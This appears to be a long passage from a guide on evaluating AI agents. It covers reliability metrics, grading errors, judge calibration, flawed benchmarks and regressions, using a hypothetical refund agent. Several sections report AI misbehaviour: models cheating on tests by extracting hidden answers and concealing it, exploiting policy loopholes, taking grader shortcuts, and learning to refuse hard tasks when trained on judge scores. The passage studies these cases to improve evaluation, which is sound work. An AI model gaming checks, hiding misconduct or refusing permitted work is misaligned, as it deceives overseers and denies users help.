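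The team can calculate time per success in the same way, but a customer cares about her own wait. If nine replies take 30 seconds and the tenth takes five and a half minutes, the average is one minute, although no customer waited close to a minute. The team should therefore also report how long the slowest 5% of trials take. Costs also vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues found large differences in computing use between repeated runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Anthropic suggests recording response times, tokens and cost per task on a fixed set of tasks, so that a team can see when a new version becomes slower or more expensive.

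### The same question in other words

Repeating a task word for word doesn't show whether the agent can handle different phrasings. One customer writes that the lid arrived cracked, and another that "the top bit is bust". In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of consistency at once. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

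| Model | One try | Same question, four times | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Opus trails Astra by less than seven percentage points on a single try, but by 29 points when all 16 answers must be correct. Refusals to answer account for about four points of Opus's shortfall. Astra's scores on these two measures are almost equal because it nearly always fails the same few questions. If it had been equally likely to fail any question, a 97.8% success rate per answer would have given only about 70% for all 16. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

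While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these rates are probably worse than the same models would achieve on everyday questions. The test also involved no agents, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Such errors would matter to a shop whose agent judges photographs of damage.

When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions, so the shop should write several phrasings of each important task. Builders can also try letting the model reason for longer. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 63.1% of families at low effort and 80.5% at high effort, but it barely improved on the vision questions. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at either setting. Longer reasoning usually costs more, so builders should check whether it helps on their own tasks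 before paying for it.

### Reliability as several properties

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They score outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, and average the scores across tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first version of the refund agent in the earlier table would score 0.25 and the second would score 1.

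Robustness is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues created disturbances by making tools fail, changing the format of the data the tools returned and rewording the instructions. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers square the difference between that number and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), average the squares across tasks and subtract the average from 1. A shop could use this measure to check whether its agent's stated confidence can help decide when to hand a case to staff.

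The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools well, but merely rewording the instructions made many perform worse. The tau-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out 24 with known errors, and each benchmark used only one harness.

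An agent can have a high consistency score and still fail most tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the full set of 50 airline tasks lists 13 agents, and the one with the most consistent outcomes, at 0.72, is also the least accurate, at 21.3%. It is consistent mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks. The faulty tasks may raise its consistency score, since an agent will reliably fail a task whose answer key is wrong.

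How much reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs without supervision.

### Severe failures and clean records

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose the shop gives its agent scores out of 100 for correct refunds, courtesy, speed and privacy, and averages them with equal weight. An agent that reveals a customer's address to a stranger in 2% of cases loses only half a point overall, and a two-point gain in courtesy would cancel that loss. At 10,000 cases a month, the agent would reveal 200 customers' addresses. If the shop makes privacy a guardrail measure, gains in courtesy can't make up for these failures.

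An agent that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n. After 60 trials without a leak, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the agent leaks in fewer than about 5% of cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. To claim a leak rate below 1% with the same confidence, the shop needs 299 clean trials, and to claim one below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

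Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as older patients. If only ten of the shop's 60 trials involved gifts, the limit for gifts is about 26%. The review framework *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says researchers should also ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. A grader that checks only the refunds table would record no privacy leaks, however many occurred.

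*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) stresses that the trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the agent leaks addresses only when a caller claims to be the customer's sister. If none of the shop's 20 tasks includes such a caller, running each task three times gives 60 trials but won't reveal the leak. The shop should run many different tasks once each to find rare failures, but it must repeat the same tasks to measure pass^k. At $0.50 per attempt, 3,000 trials would cost $1,500. Writing 3,000 realistic tasks would cost far more, so the shop would have to build most of them from past cases.

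Tests designed to provoke the failure can provide evidence with fewer trials. In Kaur's illustrative example, a testing method provokes harm 90% of the time in an unsafe system but only 10% of the time in a safe one. A single clean run then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A method that provokes harm equally often in safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence. The shop could write tasks in which a persuasive stranger asks for an address, and try them first on a version of the agent known to leak. If the tasks don't make that version leak, a clean result from the new one is little evidence that it is safe.

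## How success is judged, and what grading errors do

A success rate is the share of trials that the grader accepted, so a grading error changes the score even when the agent's work is the same. If the grader for the kettle task checks for the text "40.00" but the database stores "40", the grader marks every correct refund as a failure.

### Four ways to grade the kettle refund

A program that queries the shop's database can show whether the agent paid the right refund and left other orders alone. It is fast and cheap to run, it gives the same result every time, and the agent's closing message can't affect that result. But it checks only what its author thought of, and it can't detect a rude or misleading message to the customer.

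A program can also check the transcript. The harness records tool calls in a fixed format, so a few lines of code can confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity before it called the payment tool. Checks on wording work less well, because a search for "sorry" passes "Sorry, that's not our problem" and fails an agent that apologizes in other words. The transcript can also be wrong about the outcome, for instance if the payment tool reports success but the bank rejects the payment a minute later.

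A language model with a rubric (a written list of criteria) can judge whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, however the agent phrased it. Anthropic notes that a model costs more than a program, may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and needs to be checked against human graders. A model that reads only the conversation also can't determine whether the money moved. If the agent writes that $40 is on its way, the conversation contains little evidence to the contrary, so the team should use the database check for that question.

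An experienced member of the refunds staff can judge all of this and notice problems that nobody listed, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes enter the program. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have accepted only 68%. They were working without the automated checks they normally see, which may explain some of the rejections.

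Anthropic recommends programs wherever they can do the job, models where they can't, and people sparingly, to check the other graders.

The team must also decide how to combine the graders' verdicts. It can require every grader to pass the trial, or set a minimum for the weighted total of their scores. Anthropic favors partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay her is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps the builders see progress while they revise the agent. For the launch decision, the shop still needs a plain pass or fail, because an agent that completes only the first steps still leaves the customer without her $40.

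### Grading the route or the result

Anthropic's warning against fixed sequences of tool calls seems to conflict with advice from two Google engineers. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend "behavioral" tests that check for particular actions. In their example, a tester asks the agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the agent fails unless it calls the web search tool. An agent that answered "sunny" from memory would often be right, but only by luck. They also argue that developers can't tell why a score on a large benchmark moves by a few points, whereas a failed test of one action points to the fault.

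In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), from BMW and Amazon Web Services, record each run as a trace, a log of every model call, tool call and use of memory. They write tests against the entries in that log. They also replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prewritten replies, so that the model's part of each run is the same. At the shop, the mock could request a $40 refund on order 4127, and the test would require the harness to call the payment tool once with exactly those values. If the test fails, the fault is probably in the harness or the tool, but a pass doesn't tell the builders whether the real model would have requested that refund.

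In practice the two sides are fairly close. Mullen and Gunderman also advise against a rigid sequence for complex tasks and prefer to judge whether the agent solved the problem safely. Anthropic's own refund example requires an identity check.

The shop can decide whether a step belongs in the success criteria by asking whether it would reject a correct refund because the agent skipped that step. It would reject a refund made without verifying the customer, since the next caller might be a fraudster, but not one where the agent read the policy before the customer's order instead of after it. The test should therefore require only that the identity check come before the payment, and allow the other steps in any sequence. Builders who want to know why trials fail can record those other steps without counting them in the success rate. Where only one behavior is correct, they can also test single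 components with a mock.

### How a grader's mistakes distort a score

A grader can reject good work or accept bad work. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of truly successful trials that it passes. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of truly failed trials that it fails. If the agent's true success rate is *p*, the grader correctly passes a share *ps* of all trials and wrongly passes a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Together these give the rate that the team sees:

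observed rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose a model judges the agent's refusals with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. If 90% of the refusals are good, the observed rate is 81% (good refusals judged good) plus 1.5% (bad refusals judged good), or 82.5%. A change to the instructions then lowers the true rate to 86%. The observed rate becomes 77.4% plus 2.1%, or 79.5%, so a drop of four percentage points is measured as a drop of three.

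The same shrinkage happens at any success rate. Rearranging the formula gives *p*(*s* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*). The last part is the same for both versions of the agent and disappears when the team subtracts one score from the other:

observed difference = true difference × (*s* + *c* − 1)

The factor, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 0.75 here. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. The drop looks smaller and the observed results vary more, so the shop would need about 2.6 times as many trials to detect the drop as it would with a perfect grader.

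The scores themselves are also wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an imperfect judge makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. With the shop's judge, wrongly passed and wrongly failed attempts cancel out at a true success rate of 60%, but an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time would score 37.5%.

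A team that knows *s* and *c* can reverse the error:

true rate = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

For the shop, the corrected rate is (0.825 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 90%, which matches the true rate. But the team has to estimate *s* and *c* from transcripts that people have also graded, and a small sample makes the corrected rate uncertain. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 30%, a team needs about 200 such transcripts to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. Having the judge grade more transcripts won't remove this uncertainty.

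Small grading errors matter most for very reliable agents. If an agent succeeds in 99% of trials and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of those successes, about two thirds of the recorded failures were actually successes. METR measures agents by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports horizons for 50% and 80% reliability but not 99%, partly because broken tasks would distort the 99% figure much more.

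This assumes the judge makes the same errors on both versions of the agent. Suppose the new version writes smoother explanations, and the judge passes 95% of its good refusals instead of 90%. The new version's observed pass rate would be 83.8%, and the true four-point drop would look like a gain of 1.3 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The study used other models to judge two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than chance. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence in one comparison. The correction can therefore mislead a team that measures its judge only on the old version. The shop should have people grade transcripts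 from both versions and calculate *s* and *c* separately for each.

### Checking a model judge against people

To calibrate a judge, the team has people grade a sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares the two. Suppose the shop's staff and its judge both grade 200 refusals:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Staff fail | 6 | 34 | 40 |
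| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 144/160, or 0.90, and the specificity is 34/40, or 0.85. Staff and judge agree on 178 transcripts, or 89%, but they would agree on many even if the judge ignored what it read. Staff pass 80% of the transcripts and the judge passes 75%. If the verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 60% (0.80 × 0.75) and both would fail 5% (0.20 × 0.25), for 65% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 35% the judge achieves:

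kappa = (0.89 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

When failures are rare, two graders can have a high agreement rate even if they often disagree about which items fail. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 100 items, where two graders both pass 85, both fail 5 and split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.44. If one grader were a person and the other a model, the model would have missed half of the failures the person found. If both graders pass everything, they agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

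Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how many transcripts deserve to pass. If 95% of the refusals were good, the judge in the table would get a kappa of about 0.41 with the same error rates. The shop should therefore report sensitivity and specificity next to kappa, especially when comparing samples from different months.

The sample needs enough failures to measure specificity. Jarmak considers 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so if the judge misses one, its detection rate falls from 100% to 50%. Taking 40 of each kind from a larger pool gives a steadier detection rate, but the team must then reweight the results to estimate overall agreement. The shop could look for failures among refusals that customers appealed and staff overturned.

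Shopify followed a similar procedure with Sidekick, an agent that helps merchants run their online stores. According to Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, at least three product experts label real conversations on several criteria, and the company treats the experts' agreement with one another as the upper limit for a judge. Its first judges were barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02. Shopify raised this to 0.61 by revising the judges' instructions, compared with 0.69 among the experts. It then replaces the judge with a person in randomly chosen conversations, and trusts the judge once it is hard to tell which of them did the grading.

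Shopify doesn't say how many conversations these figures are based on, or whether it measured the final kappa on conversations it hadn't used to revise the instructions. The shop should keep a separate set of conversations for that final measurement, because a judge's instructions, like an agent's, can fit the examples used to revise them too closely. If the shop's own experts often disagree with each other, it should clarify the criterion before spending more time on the judge.

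Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each criterion. If a single judge gives one overall mark, the team can't tell which criterion it judges badly. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, so that it doesn't invent a verdict. A person should then grade the trials marked "Unknown". If the team dropped them, it would probably lose more of the difficult cases than the easy ones, and the score would rise.

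Scores from an old judge also can't be compared with scores from a new one. Suppose the provider retires the model behind the shop's judge, and the replacement has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 each. The same refusals that scored 82.5% now score 86%, although the agent hasn't changed. Before comparing versions, the team should use the new judge to regrade the stored transcripts of its reference version, the baseline for later ones. The same applies when someone edits the judge's instructions.

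### When correct work fails

Programs also make grading errors, and some well-known benchmarks have contained many. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, explains the difference. Most of the gain came from replacing the developers' own harness with Anthropic's Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%. Repairs to the grading added the other 17 points. The developers accepted Opus's answers on eight tasks that the grading program had marked wrong, and removed a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

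Some of the errors came from a reasonable method for deciding how close an answer had to be. The developers had run each task three times by hand and based the tolerance on the spread of the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the tolerance was zero, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic cites an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader required 96.124991… Nobody noticed while the best agents scored about 20%, because most of their answers were wrong anyway. As agents improve, faulty tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

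The developers rechecked answers that the grading program had rejected. That kind of review can only raise a score, because it never finds bad work that the program accepted. They mention that another benchmark, tau-bench, accepted bad work by counting empty responses as successes. The shop should therefore recheck a sample of passes as well as the failures.

A grader can also penalize an agent for following instructions. Anthropic reports that some of METR's tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models such as Claude that stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored it did better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a wider cleanup in which METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

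OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a new function to have a name that the task description never mentioned, and many valid repairs therefore failed. The reviewed tasks were chosen for being difficult, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

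OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests demand details that the instructions leave out, and others are so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. In a separate review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This gap is relevant to any team that uses a model to audit its own tests.

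### A verdict that depends on the policy

The flight booking that tau2-bench marked wrong is harder to judge. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, so the grader treated a refusal as the correct answer. But the airline also lets passengers upgrade their cabin and allows flight changes in higher cabins, so Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer and then changed his flight. In other trials, the model canceled a booking and made a new one for the desired date.

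Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)", though it adds that clever ways around a rule could count as cheating in other settings. Anthropic is more critical in the model's system card, a longer technical report, where it acknowledges that the model acted against the policy's apparent intent and advises against using the airline tasks to compare models. When the company reworded the policy to forbid every way of changing a flight, the model stopped using the loopholes. The original policy left unclear whether the airline objected to one procedure or to the result, and a grader could not resolve that ambiguity.

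Anthropic corrected this and several other faults in the airline tasks and ran its models again:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The original tasks gave a team no reason to prefer Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5, but on the corrected tasks Opus 4.5 leads by ten percentage points, and Opus 4.1 has caught up with Sonnet 4.5. The grading faults had affected the models unequally, the situation Fiedler warns about. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was repairing a test of its own models, but it sent its corrections to the benchmark's creators, who can check them. Repairs can also make an apparent improvement disappear.

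The shop could face the same problem if it allowed exchanges but not refunds on opened headphones. An agent might exchange the headphones for a kettle and then refund the unopened kettle. This would satisfy the customer but get around the refund rule, so the finance department would want to rewrite the policy. Until it does, the builders should set such trials aside for the policy's owner to decide.

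### Work that passes the tests but that nobody would accept

A grading program can be right about everything it checks and still accept work that an expert would reject. In the study mentioned earlier, METR also had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 agent-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing changes, even after METR adjusted for the many human-written changes they also rejected. The agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers graded the work than when the tests did.

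Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

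One response to grading errors is to let the people who would have to accept the work design the grader. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark built with more than 20 maintainers. They wrote tasks for their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would accept. The benchmark grades solutions with automated tests, rubrics and other checks. Cognition reports that it wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro.

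The shop can do this on a much smaller scale by having staff review 50 refunds that passed the database check and answer "Would you have sent this?" for each one. They might find that the agent pays the right amount but then promises a free replacement lid that the shop doesn't stock. If that happens often, the team should add a criterion for promises.

### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also pass without doing the task. It may find the expected answer somewhere in the test environment, exploit a fault in the grader, or produce only what the grader looks for. Suppose the builders test the agent on a copy of the shop's database that includes a column with the correct refund for each order. The agent can then pass every task by reading that column, without opening the returns policy. Real orders have no such column, so the score would be almost useless for predicting how the agent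 will treat customers.

Training can encourage this behavior. When Shopify used its judges' scores as rewards to train Sidekick's model, the model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. Asked to find customers whose accounts were enabled, it searched for the tag "enabled" rather than using the account status field. Shopify had to update both its programs and its judges to catch these shortcuts. Builders who repeatedly revise an agent's instructions to raise one judge's scores may run into the same problem more slowly.

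The way a team counts such trials can decide the result. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated length of task that it could complete half the time depended heavily on what METR did with these trials:

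| Treatment of cheating trials | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the trials with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. A team should decide how to handle cheating before it sees the scores, and report how many trials that decision affected.

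To find these trials, someone has to look at how the agent passed. METR uses models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check them. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Anthropic searched the transcripts of Opus 4.5's correct answers for visits to websites known to contain the answers and for the words "last exam". A model flagged further cases, and people reviewed them all before changing any grade.

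Anthropic's staff don't accept a score until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it. The shop's builders could start with passes that took unusually few steps, passes in which the agent never opened the policy, and tasks that suddenly passed after months of failure. They should add a random sample, since some shortcuts look normal. They should also rely more on the recorded tool calls than on the agent's explanation, because METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehavior.

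Once builders find a shortcut, they should close it and rerun the task, because an agent that took the shortcut may also be able to do the work properly. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. After the model's release, a better check flagged 11 more answers that several agents working together had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents solved eight of the 11.

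## What counts as a regression

Once the shop trusts its graders, it can use them to compare two versions of its agent. Suppose the builders add an instruction to keep replies short, and a week later someone in the refunds department complains that the agent has got worse. She may well be right, but her complaint is too vague to test. The builders don't know what the agent does worse, which version she is comparing it with, or whether the new instruction contributed.

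A regression occurs when a change makes an agent worse at something it did acceptably before. A team that claims one should be able to name the reference version, the change, the quantity that got worse and its grounds for blaming the change. For example, the team might report that version 11 gave the customer a reason in 94% of refusals, while version 12, which differs only in the line about short replies, did so in 71% on the same tasks and with the same grader.

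A drop in a measured quantity is a regression only if that quantity mattered before the change. A harness can record dozens of numbers for every trial, and some will fall after any edit. If the builders asked for shorter messages, a one-third drop in length is not a regression. The shop's statement of success and its guardrail measures settle most such cases in advance, but people also come to rely on things nobody wrote down. For example, every refund message may have included the order number, which customers quoted when they called their bank. If old support messages show that they did, losing the number is a regression, and the team should add it to the list of things to check.

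A report of a regression should identify both versions exactly. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol in November 2026, early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers, despite strong benchmark results. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some reviewers missed last-minute improvements to the models. If so, some of the criticism concerned versions that customers never used. A tester who had recorded the exact version could have repeated the same tasks on the released one.

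### Losses with other explanations

Suppose version 12 passes 88% of the suite, and version 11 passed 92% a month ago. Before the builders conclude that the new instruction caused the drop, they should run version 11 again this week on the same tasks with the same grader. If it also scores about 88% now, the instruction probably isn't the cause. Last month's score may have been high by chance, or something that both versions depend on may have changed, such as a field in the payment tool or the provider's servers. The rerun can't show which explanation is right. Comparing the two current scores also can't reveal a loss that both versions share, so the builders need to keep the old score as well.

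Figures from live use are harder to compare because the customers change too. Many more people write about gifts after the holidays, so version 12 may settle fewer cases in January than version 11 did in November only because the cases are harder. Or the shop may cut its return window from 30 days to 14 while the agent still reads the old policy. The agent then starts to pay wrong refunds even though its behavior hasn't changed. The shop has to fix this quickly, but going back to version 11 won't help.

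A stricter grader can produce a drop in the same way, and the team can expose it by regrading the stored transcripts.

A loss that a team accepts in exchange for a gain is a trade-off rather than a regression, but only if the team wrote down what it would give up, and how much, before it saw the results. For example, the shop might tell its agent to hand over every claim above $200, expecting handovers to rise from 30% of cases to about 34% in exchange for fewer expensive mistakes. If handovers rise to 45% instead, the increase beyond what the team agreed to is a regression.

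Complaints can also increase when the agent performs as well as before. Staff who were pleased in the first month that the agent settled two thirds of cases may be annoyed a year later that it still can't settle the rest. The builders can check by running the first month's version on today's tasks, if the provider still offers the model it used. If the old version does no better than the current one, people have come to expect more.

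Expecting more than equal scores may still be reasonable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, discusses the finding that they behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. He sees equal scores as falling behind, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. By the definition used here, equal scores on the same tests aren't a regression, but they could still be a good reason not to release a new model if it will do more dangerous work than the old one did.

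### When the average rises and some customers lose

Suppose the builders run the old and new versions once each on 200 tasks:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 160 | 8 | 168 |
| Old version fails | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The agent's success rate has risen from 84% to 88%, but the new version fails eight tasks that the old one passed. These changes from pass to fail are called negative flips. They don't show up in the overall success rate because 16 other tasks went from failing to passing. A team that looks only at the two success rates would see a four-point improvement and release the new version.

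In ordinary software, one newly failing test is usually enough to establish a fault. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, argue that this doesn't hold for systems built on language models, because their outputs vary and a single failure therefore reveals little. The overall score doesn't show which behavior has worsened, so they recommend judging regressions by slices, which are groups of related tasks within a suite.

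Here is the same comparison by slice:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 80 | 70 (88%) | 76 (95%) |
| Late returns | 60 | 48 (80%) | 54 (90%) |
| Gifts without an order number | 20 | 16 (80%) | 9 (45%) |
| Questions about other people's orders | 40 | 34 (85%) | 37 (93%) |

Seven of the eight negative flips are gift cases. Eight flips scattered across the suite could easily be luck, but seven among the 20 gift cases, with no flips in the other direction, are worth investigating. The transcripts might show that the agent, now instructed to be brief, has stopped asking who bought the gift and when, and so can't find the order. If the gift cases pass again when the builders remove the instruction, the shop has a regression for one group of customers, even though the agent serves everybody else better. The shop could still release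 the new version and send gift cases to staff until the builders have fixed the instruction.

Deciding which tasks belong together is the hard part. Muse and colleagues want the tasks in a slice to resemble each other and the agent to mostly succeed or mostly fail on them, so that a few tasks can represent the rest. Their program, CASPER, forms slices automatically from transcripts of the old version. It uses patterns in how the agent worked, for example how it moved between exploring the code, editing it and testing the result. On software repairs, its slices had more consistent results than those of two standard clustering methods.

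The shop should probably start with groups its staff already recognize, because the finance department can decide what to do about "gifts" but not about a cluster of similar-looking transcripts. It should also name the groups before it sees any results, because someone who chooses them afterwards will nearly always find one that got worse.

Muse and colleagues describe a rule under which the whole test fails if any slice scores below a threshold, such as the previous version's score. That seems too strict for small slices. When nothing has really changed, each slice has almost an even chance of scoring slightly lower than last time, so a suite with four slices would usually fail. The shop needs to allow for some chance variation in each slice's score. A slice of five tasks is too small to be much use, because one failure lowers its score by 20 points.

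### The same success at twice the cost

An agent can meet every launch criterion and still be worse than the version it replaces. Suppose version 12 pays exactly the right refund as often as version 11 does, but each attempt costs $1.00 instead of $0.50. The cautious agent's cost per case rises from $3.20 to $3.70, which adds $5,000 a month at 10,000 cases. This is a regression, because the shop cared about cost from the start. A check against the launch threshold wouldn't reveal it, because $3.70 is still under the shop's limit of $4.00.

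The best evidence on losses of this kind comes from the study of Qwen Code, in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues varied the harness and kept the model fixed. They hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that no provider could change it during the experiment. They tested 35 releases, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, on 50 software faults from SWE-bench Verified. Each release attempted every fault twice, which made 3,500 trials. The sample matched the difficulty of the full benchmark, except that it had none of the very few faults that take a person more than four hours to fix. The agent had ten minutes per trial, and a trial succeeded only if the repaired program passed all its tests.

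On average, the releases solved 30.5% of the faults. Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest, v0.0.14, was among the best. Each release's figure comes from only 100 trials, so some of the variation is due to chance. The researchers found no significant trend from the first release to the last (a rank correlation of 0.21, with *p* = 0.23).

Token use did rise, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest nine, an increase of about 70%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute part of this increase to two changes. The first message to the model, which contains the instructions and tool definitions, grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns to finish. These changes compound because every extra turn resends the whole conversation.

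Two pairs of releases show what this looked like from one version to the next. The last column divides the tokens per task by the share of faults solved:

| Release | Faults solved | Tokens per task | Tool calls per task | Tokens per solved fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1.4 | 26% | 216,600 | 7.28 | 833,000 |
| v0.1.5 | 26% | 329,900 | 10.59 | 1,269,000 |
| v0.2.3 | 26% | 259,000 | 9.19 | 996,000 |
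| v0.3.0 | 33% | 599,600 | 10.59 | 1,817,000 |

Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4. It solved the same share of faults but used 52% more tokens. Of the six sets of changes in the release, two directly affected how the agent worked. One rewrote the tools that search a program's files, and the other changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Either could have caused the increase, and nobody can tell which without running a version with only one of them.

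This is a regression by the definition above because the reference version and the change are identified, the model stayed the same, and users had already complained publicly about how many tokens Qwen Code consumed. But the result depends on the choice of reference version. Version 0.1.4 used unusually few tokens. Version 0.1.5 used about 16% fewer than the average of the first nine releases, so a team with an older reference version would have recorded an improvement.

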